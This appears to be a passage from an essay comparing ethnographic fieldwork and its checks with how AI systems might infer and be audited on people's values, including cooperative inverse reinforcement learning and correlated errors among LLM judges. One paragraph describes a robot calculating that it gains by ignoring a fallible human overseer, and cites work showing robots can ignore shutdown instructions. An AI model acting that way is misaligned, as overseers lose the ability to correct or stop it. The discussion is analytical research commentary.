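Most of the evidence that taking part guards against error comes from stories like this one, and ethnographers have little reason to publish the corrections they ignored. Whether people correct an observer also depends on the observer's rank. Briggs's hosts treated her as a daughter, so they were willing to correct her. The Dogon treated Griaule as a superior, and he could have taken part in village life for decades without anyone telling him he was wrong about the beetles.

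An AI system can make mistakes and take corrections, as chatbots do every day. But users usually correct a chatbot to get a better answer, and seldom to teach it how a decent member of the community behaves. Briggs also depended on her hosts through an Arctic winter, so she needed to understand what she had done. A chatbot can't be lonely or cold, and people who dislike what it says can end the conversation instead of correcting it.

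### Learning by working together

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, is probably the closest AI researchers have come to participant observation. It set out the mathematics behind Russell's assistance games, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, which represents what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot doesn't. It starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches her. Both try to make the reward high, which gives her an incentive to teach the robot what she wants and gives the robot an incentive to learn it.

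One of the paper's examples shows why teaching can differ from ordinary behaviour. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.48 to her and a staple 0.52. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. But the robot would infer that she preferred staples and make 90 more, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. So she does better by making one of each, even though she likes that slightly less than two staples. A system that only watched her working alone would see her make two staples, and would not learn how slight her preference is.

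The same framework can give a robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot in charge of the village yam store has a plan that is equally likely to gain the villagers 10 units or lose them 8. If it goes ahead, the villagers gain 1 unit on average. If it first asks a villager who always rejects bad plans and accepts good ones, they gain 5. But if she decides wrongly 45 per cent of the time, the average gain from asking falls to 0.95, and the robot does slightly better by ignoring her. Whether it listens depends on what it assumes about her judgement, which is the problem of the planner again. In 2017 Ryan Carey showed that robots of this kind can ignore an instruction to shut down if their model of the person or of the possible rewards is wrong.

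For years researchers could solve these games only in very simple settings. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game *Minecraft* without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs they wanted. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish.

That is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal by working beside someone. But the researchers knew that the goal was a house, and could describe every possible house in terms of blocks. The assistant was uncertain only about which design on its list was the goal. If a robot in the Trobriands had a list of possible values that left out banana-leaf bundles, it might work beside the women and never learn what the bundles were for.

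### What future systems could change

Observing at a larger scale greatly reduces chance errors. With 100 times as many observations, the margin on Johnson's weaving estimate would fall from 20 minutes to two. A larger system could also cover winter as well as summer, every house in the village, and languages that few outsiders learn. But Price still would not have learned about the stolen water this way, since the farmers kept no record of it.

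A satellite or a soil sensor might have shown that one field was wetter than its owner's share of water would allow. The range of things that can be recorded keeps expanding, and this is a serious objection to the claim that much of life will always go unrecorded. But a sensor couldn't show whether the farmers considered taking extra water to be theft or something neighbours quietly tolerate in a dry week. The farmers told Price about it in private, which is some evidence that they saw it as wrong, or at least as risky to admit.

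Future systems might earn that kind of confidence. A household robot could spend years with a family, speak the local language, remember earlier quarrels, and make mistakes that the family corrects. Some people already find a machine easier to confide in than a person. Briggs also began as an outsider, and nothing in the ethnographers' experience shows that only a human could learn this way.

Much would depend on who controlled the robot. If the farmers thought it reported to the water authority, they would hide more from it than from a passing stranger. Villagers might trust it more if they owned it and could inspect or delete what it had learned. They could also be allowed to send it away, although a robot that didn't mind leaving would still have less at stake than Briggs did. A robot that people trusted this much would probably also influence them, as Griaule's work influenced one of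 his interpreters. With a copy in every house, it could spread its mistakes through the village faster than Griaule did.

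## How are finished ethnographies checked, and would the same checks work on an AI system?

An ethnographer can live in a village for years, learn the language, visit every house and still publish a mistake. Other people can check the account by going back to the village, reading the field notes, asking how the ethnographer's background and assumptions may have shaped it, or showing it to the people it describes. Most published ethnographies have had little of this checking.

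### Going back

Restudies have produced some of anthropology's clearest corrections. Weiner found the women's wealth that Malinowski had neglected, and van Beek found that Dogon villagers didn't recognise the myths Griaule had reported. Deborah Gewertz and Frederick Errington re-examined Mead's account of the Chambri of New Guinea and concluded that she had misunderstood them because she relied on a Western idea of the self.

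Few anthropologists have set out to test a colleague in this way. Lowell Holmes thought his 1954 trip to Manu'a might be the first restudy meant specifically to check an earlier observer's reliability. According to *Falsification And Fieldwork In Recent American Anthropology*, his adviser Melville Herskovits suggested the trip partly because he and other scholars already doubted Mead's findings. If Herskovits was also the adviser who made Holmes soften his criticisms, Holmes was not a very independent observer.

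The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes argued in 1984 that no restudy could falsify Mead, because the moment Mead recorded in 1925 had passed. That is true of some claims, such as how many girls on Ta'ū had lovers that year. But ethnographers usually make claims that go beyond a single moment. For example, Turnbull's explanation of Ik selfishness implied a prediction that later visitors could test, and the prediction turned out to be wrong.

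When a restudy contradicts the first account, it is hard to tell error from change, as Redfield and Lewis found at Tepoztlán. It would be better to send two ethnographers to the same village at the same time and not let them compare notes. This has usually seemed a waste of scarce ethnographers, but a developer could do it cheaply with two AI systems, though the check would work only if they didn't make the same mistakes.

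### Alice Goffman's notebooks

Readers who can't return to the field site can ask to see the notes, as Shankman did with Freeman's papers. Nobody can see the notes for *On the Run* (2014), the American sociologist Alice Goffman's book about young black men in a poor Philadelphia neighbourhood she called 6th Street. After six years of fieldwork, Goffman argued that fear of arrest kept the men away from jobs, hospitals and their own families. According to a press clipping on a University of Wisconsin–Madison website, she then shredded her notebooks and disposed of the hard drive.

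She had good reason to worry about who might read them. In 2004, police questioned her about her roommates, who sold drugs, and threatened her with criminal charges, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Trapped* (2014). The Daily Illini's *Wisconsin professor under fire for alleged dishonesty in book* (2015) reports that the chair of her department said many sociologists would support a decision to destroy notes.

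In 2015 an anonymous critic sent hundreds of academics a document of about 60 pages accusing Goffman of inventing events. Her university investigated the accusations and found them without merit. Lubet, in *Ethics On The Run*, also doubted that several incidents had happened as she described them. In the most important case, Goffman wrote that the police routinely checked hospital visitor lists for wanted men, and that she had watched officers arrest a new father on a maternity ward.

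In *Alice Goffman's Implausible Ethnography*, Campos (2015) reports that he and three other investigators found nobody in the city's criminal justice system who had heard of this practice. They had asked defence lawyers, who would have had every reason to complain about it. Campos also noticed that Goffman described visiting a man called Chuck in jail in the autumn of 2007, although by her own account Chuck had been murdered that summer. She had explained a similar problem elsewhere in the book by saying she scrambled the dates of court hearings to protect people's identities, but Campos replied that this couldn't account for the jail visit. Her attempt to disguise Chuck had also failed, since Campos found his real name and criminal record online in ten minutes.

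In *I Fact-checked Alice Goffman With Her Subjects*, the journalist Jesse Singal (2015) describes going to Philadelphia to look for the people in Goffman's book. He met Chuck's mother and Chuck's friend Josh, who confirmed many details, some before Singal asked about them. He concluded that the book was almost entirely true. But workers at one children's hospital told his magazine that they didn't pass visitors' names to the police. Josh did remember police arresting a friend on a maternity ward, though he said they wanted the man for very serious crimes, while the father in the book had broken his parole by driving without a licence. If Goffman and Josh meant the same arrest, this difference matters a great deal to her argument about policing.

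The notebooks might have shown whether Goffman wrote about the arrest that night and what the officers told her, but they couldn't have shown whether the officers were telling the truth about their usual practice. According to the review in La Vie des idées (2016), without the notebooks readers can only decide whether to believe Goffman on many of the details.

Ethnographers still disagree about sharing their field notes. Jerolmack, Murphy and Reyes (2024), in *Ethnography in the open science and digital age*, describe a range of positions. Lubet wants ethnographers to name their sources and check facts, and perhaps to share raw data. Shamus Khan and his colleagues, who studied college students' sex lives, think the students would have told them less if the researchers had planned to share the data, and that the notes would have meant little without everything that might identify someone.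 Other ethnographers, on Oxford University Press's blog (2024), say their notes are mostly half-sentences in several languages, with abbreviations that only they understand. They also object to shared notes becoming material for generative AI.

A compromise is to let outsiders read the notes under a confidentiality agreement. The Center for Ethnography's *Reanalysis, collaboration, data transparency and sharing, and online communities* contrasts this option with destroying the notes. Under such an agreement, a trusted reader could have looked up the maternity ward without publishing anyone's name. But the agreement wouldn't necessarily stop a court from demanding the notes, which is the danger Goffman had in mind.

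### Malinowski's diary

Field notes record what an ethnographer noticed, but they often leave out how the ethnographer felt about the people. In 1967 Malinowski's widow published the diaries he had kept in New Guinea, which he wrote in Polish and apparently never meant anyone else to read. They are full of illness, sexual longing and contempt for the people around him, whom he often called by a word that the translator rendered as a racial slur. The diaries surprised anthropologists, who had admired Malinowski's books for seeing life from the islanders' point of view. Geertz at first called the diaries "gross" and "tiresome", though twenty years later he praised them as a masterpiece. Scholars still dispute whether they discredit the fieldwork or only show that Malinowski was lonely and often in a bad mood.

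*Writing Culture* (1986), a collection edited by James Clifford and George Marcus, examined ethnographies as pieces of writing. It argued that every account is partial and that an impersonal, authoritative style hides the person who produced it. Many anthropologists now tell readers about their own background, politics and relationship to the people they studied, a practice called reflexivity. Feminist anthropologists complained that the editors had ignored women who had been writing this way for years. Other critics feared that anthropologists would write mainly about themselves.

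Stating a bias doesn't remove it, and may make things worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An ethnographer's upbringing is different from a cash incentive, so the result may not carry over, but readers of an ethnography also have to guess how much to discount its claims.

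Malinowski's diary shows how little it can help to know an ethnographer's prejudices. A reader who knew every prejudice in it still couldn't have worked out that Trobriand women were giving away thousands of bundles of banana leaves. Knowing that Malinowski was a man might have prompted a reader to ask about women's wealth, but finding the answer still required fieldwork.

### Showing people the book

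An account can fail Kluckhohn's check and still be true. Josh, for example, told Singal that Goffman had been too honest. He worried that readers would take the violence in her book as a reason for more policing, though she had meant to argue for less.

In 1979 Scheper-Hughes published a book about mental illness in an Irish village she called Ballybran. The villagers recognised themselves and one another despite the false names. One told her that whispering something across a shop counter was different from seeing it in print. When she returned in 1999, villagers made her leave. She later accepted that she should have written more about the village's strengths.

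People may dislike an ethnographer's book because it is wrong, one-sided or embarrassingly accurate, so the ethnographer needs to ask which passages they object to and why. Praise needs the same care. For example, Chuck's mother vouched for Goffman's honesty, but she hadn't finished the book and considered Goffman part of the family.

### Killing the Strange Bird

Researchers can also reread another observer's old notes about people they have never met. Between 1958 and 1960 the American anthropologists Arthur and Margery Wolf and their Taiwanese assistants recorded the lives of more than 200 children in Xia Xizhou, a village near Taipei. They never published a systematic analysis of these notes, partly because Arthur Wolf had no computer that could handle so much text. In 2018 his widow let the anthropologist Jing Xu use the notes. *Reading children's moral dramas in anthropological fieldnotes*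 (Xu and Hernandez, 2025) explains how Xu and a data scientist reread them with the help of language models.

The children's answers depended on who asked. They told a village teenager, called MC in the notes, that they would hit back if another child hit them. On a questionnaire that Arthur Wolf gave them at school, in Mandarin, they tended to choose "do nothing", the answer adults approved of. In MC's observations of their play, more than 80 per cent of the children took part in some physical aggression, which fit what they had told her.

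The first model, S-BERT, turns a passage into a list of 768 numbers, so passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Xu and Hernandez used it to measure how close each of 1,678 observations came to six themes. On a random sample, its rankings largely matched Xu's. Conflict came first in 827 observations, play in 759 and cooperation in only 37.

When Xu read the notes herself, she found that some of the conflicts were games. In one, three boys threatened to kill a "Strange Bird" with anti-aircraft guns and Nike missiles. The bird was a seven-year-old girl pretending to be a military aircraft. They were playing a year after a military crisis between Taiwan and mainland China, in a village about 13 kilometres from a Nike missile unit. S-BERT gave one playful duel a higher conflict score than a real fight.

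Xu then gave 24 of these pretend fights to GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model. It generally classified them as play and described the settings well, but gave them high scores for conflict and fairly low ones for cooperation. It labelled a game about killing a pig cruel and violent, and did not identify that the children were copying a festival at which people in northern Taiwan offer pigs to the local temples. It also labelled children selfish for caring about their marks in a game of school. Xu thinks this reflects Western disapproval of a kind of competition that Chinese communities have long considered a virtue.

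Some of these misreadings are debatable. In the duel that S-BERT scored highly, the smaller boy complained twice that his opponent never admitted to being hit, so the boys had a real disagreement. Xu wasn't in the village either, and could only infer that the hitting in the school game was light. She acknowledges that she judged the model's answers partly from her experience as a Han Chinese daughter and mother.

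GPT-3.5-turbo is also several generations old, and a current model would probably realise that a "bird" people shoot at with anti-aircraft guns is an aircraft. But this episode would no longer be a good test, because Xu's explanation of it was published in 2025 and may be in the model's training text.

Xu's reading of the game relies a good deal on a note MC added for Arthur Wolf, explaining that the Strange Bird came from a recent film. Someone who rereads old notes can correct the first observer's interpretation, but usually can't recover what that observer left out.

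### Should a machine interpret field notes?

In 2025 Tanisha Jowsey and other qualitative researchers published an open letter rejecting generative AI for reflexive research, in which the researcher's own judgement is part of the method. CGIAR, an agricultural research organisation, summarises their argument this way: AI produces statistical predictions without context or experience, so it cannot offer meaningful insight. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, replied that rejecting AI completely reflects a misunderstanding of how researchers already use these tools and risks isolating the field. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, argued that a machine needn't be reflexive if it makes the researcher more reflexive.

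Xu's project gives the letter's critics some support. She singled out the pretend fights because S-BERT had misread them, so the mistake led her to a better question. But she recognised it only because she knew the archive well. A company that ran the same program on notes from a thousand villages, without anyone like Xu to read them, might mistake pretend fights for real ones and overestimate how violent the world's children are.

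The letter's argument about experience doesn't show whether a particular interpretation is right. Benedict had experience and context but may still have mistaken Zuni manners for a lack of ambition. Researchers need a way to test interpretations no matter who produces them, and *Uses and Misuses of Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* argues that they don't yet have one for interpretations produced by language models.

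### Would a second model catch the first one's mistakes?

The obvious way to restudy an AI system's account is to give the same evidence to a model from another company. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving several models questions with known answers and calculating ρ, the average correlation between their errors. A group of *n* models then provides about as much independent evidence as

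*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

separate judges. With ρ at 0, ten models count as ten judges. With ρ at 1, they count as one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers to a prompt was better. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the three models count as about 1.4 independent judges. A second model like these would catch only about 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes, compared with about 92 per cent if their errors were independent.

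Bigger groups of models don't help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they gave about as much evidence as two independent votes. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine agreed on 319 and were wrong on about 9 per cent of those. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

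Kohli estimated that panels of people provide roughly twice as many independent votes. This comparison somewhat favors people because it treats them as interchangeable, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. It also counts the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people shared, such as the students' belief that Burton had played Spartacus, would not count as one.

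Forecasting gives a fairer comparison, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made fewer errors overall, but had more of them in common, even when the models came from different companies. Another model is therefore less likely to catch the errors that remain.

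Mixing strong and weak models brings in more independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the group went from providing as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges to as much as 3.8. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that models share. In a study of a people's values, those examples would have to come largely from the people themselves.

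None of these experiments tested models on interpreting a way of life, so nobody knows how strongly their errors would correlate on that task. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since the models have probably all learned about the Zuni from Benedict. For now, a second model is a weaker check than an independent ethnographer. A better restudy would use new evidence and have people who grew up in the community do some of the interpreting.

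### What the checks would require of an AI system

A developer could keep far better notes than Goffman or Malinowski did. A log could record what the system observed, which version of the model interpreted it, what the system concluded and how confident it was. An investigator could then trace a conclusion such as "she gives out of generosity" back to particular baskets on particular days. A log from someone's home would also be extremely useful to the police, a jealous husband or an insurance company. Villagers might reasonably refuse to have it in the house unless they could delete it and control who read it. Deleting it would protect them, but it would also destroy the evidence needed to check the system's conclusions, just as shredding a notebook does for an ethnographer's.

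For an AI system, a statement of position would be a published list of its assumptions about how people choose, such as how erratic they are and how heavily they discount the future. This could be more useful than an ethnographer's statement, because an investigator can change an assumption and run the program again on the same record, while nobody can repeat Redfield's 1926 fieldwork using Lewis's theory. If a tiny change in the discount rate reverses the answer, as it did for the woman with the yams, the developer should report that her feelings about giving remain unknown.

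A language model's assumptions are harder to publish, because no one wrote them down. A chatbot can write fluently about its Western bias, but its account may not describe how it interprets people. Experiments like Liu and colleagues' test of predicted gambles are better evidence of its assumptions.

A system should also have to predict unseen behaviour in conditions where rival explanations disagree. Predicting another ordinary harvest is too easy, since a program can do that just by copying people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system assigns a 70 per cent probability that the woman with the yams gives from conviction and 30 per cent that she fears gossip. The village then stops punishing people who keep their harvest. Before she decides, the system records that a convinced woman would still give 90 per cent of the time and a fearful one 20 per cent. If she keeps her next basket,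 the probability of conviction falls to about 23 per cent. An outsider should hold the prediction so that nobody can change it afterwards.

People would also need a way to see and contest what the system had inferred about them. European law lets people see the personal data organisations hold on them and have errors corrected. But the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that it gives people much less control over what organisations infer about them, and proposed a right to reasonable inferences.

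The system shouldn't automatically accept every objection as a correction, because a man who beats his sister could then erase the evidence by denying it. It could instead keep the inference and record the objection with it, along with the reason for it. When a decision mainly affects the person who objects, as when a helper is deciding whether to offer to sell her yams, the system should usually defer to her.

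Claims about a whole people are harder to contest, because no single member has the authority to accept or reject them for everyone. Malopa'upo Isaia, the chief who wanted Mead's account of Samoa withdrawn, could not speak for the girls who had told her about their lovers. An AI developer would have to let members of a community object separately, and some would need to do it without their chiefs or families finding out.
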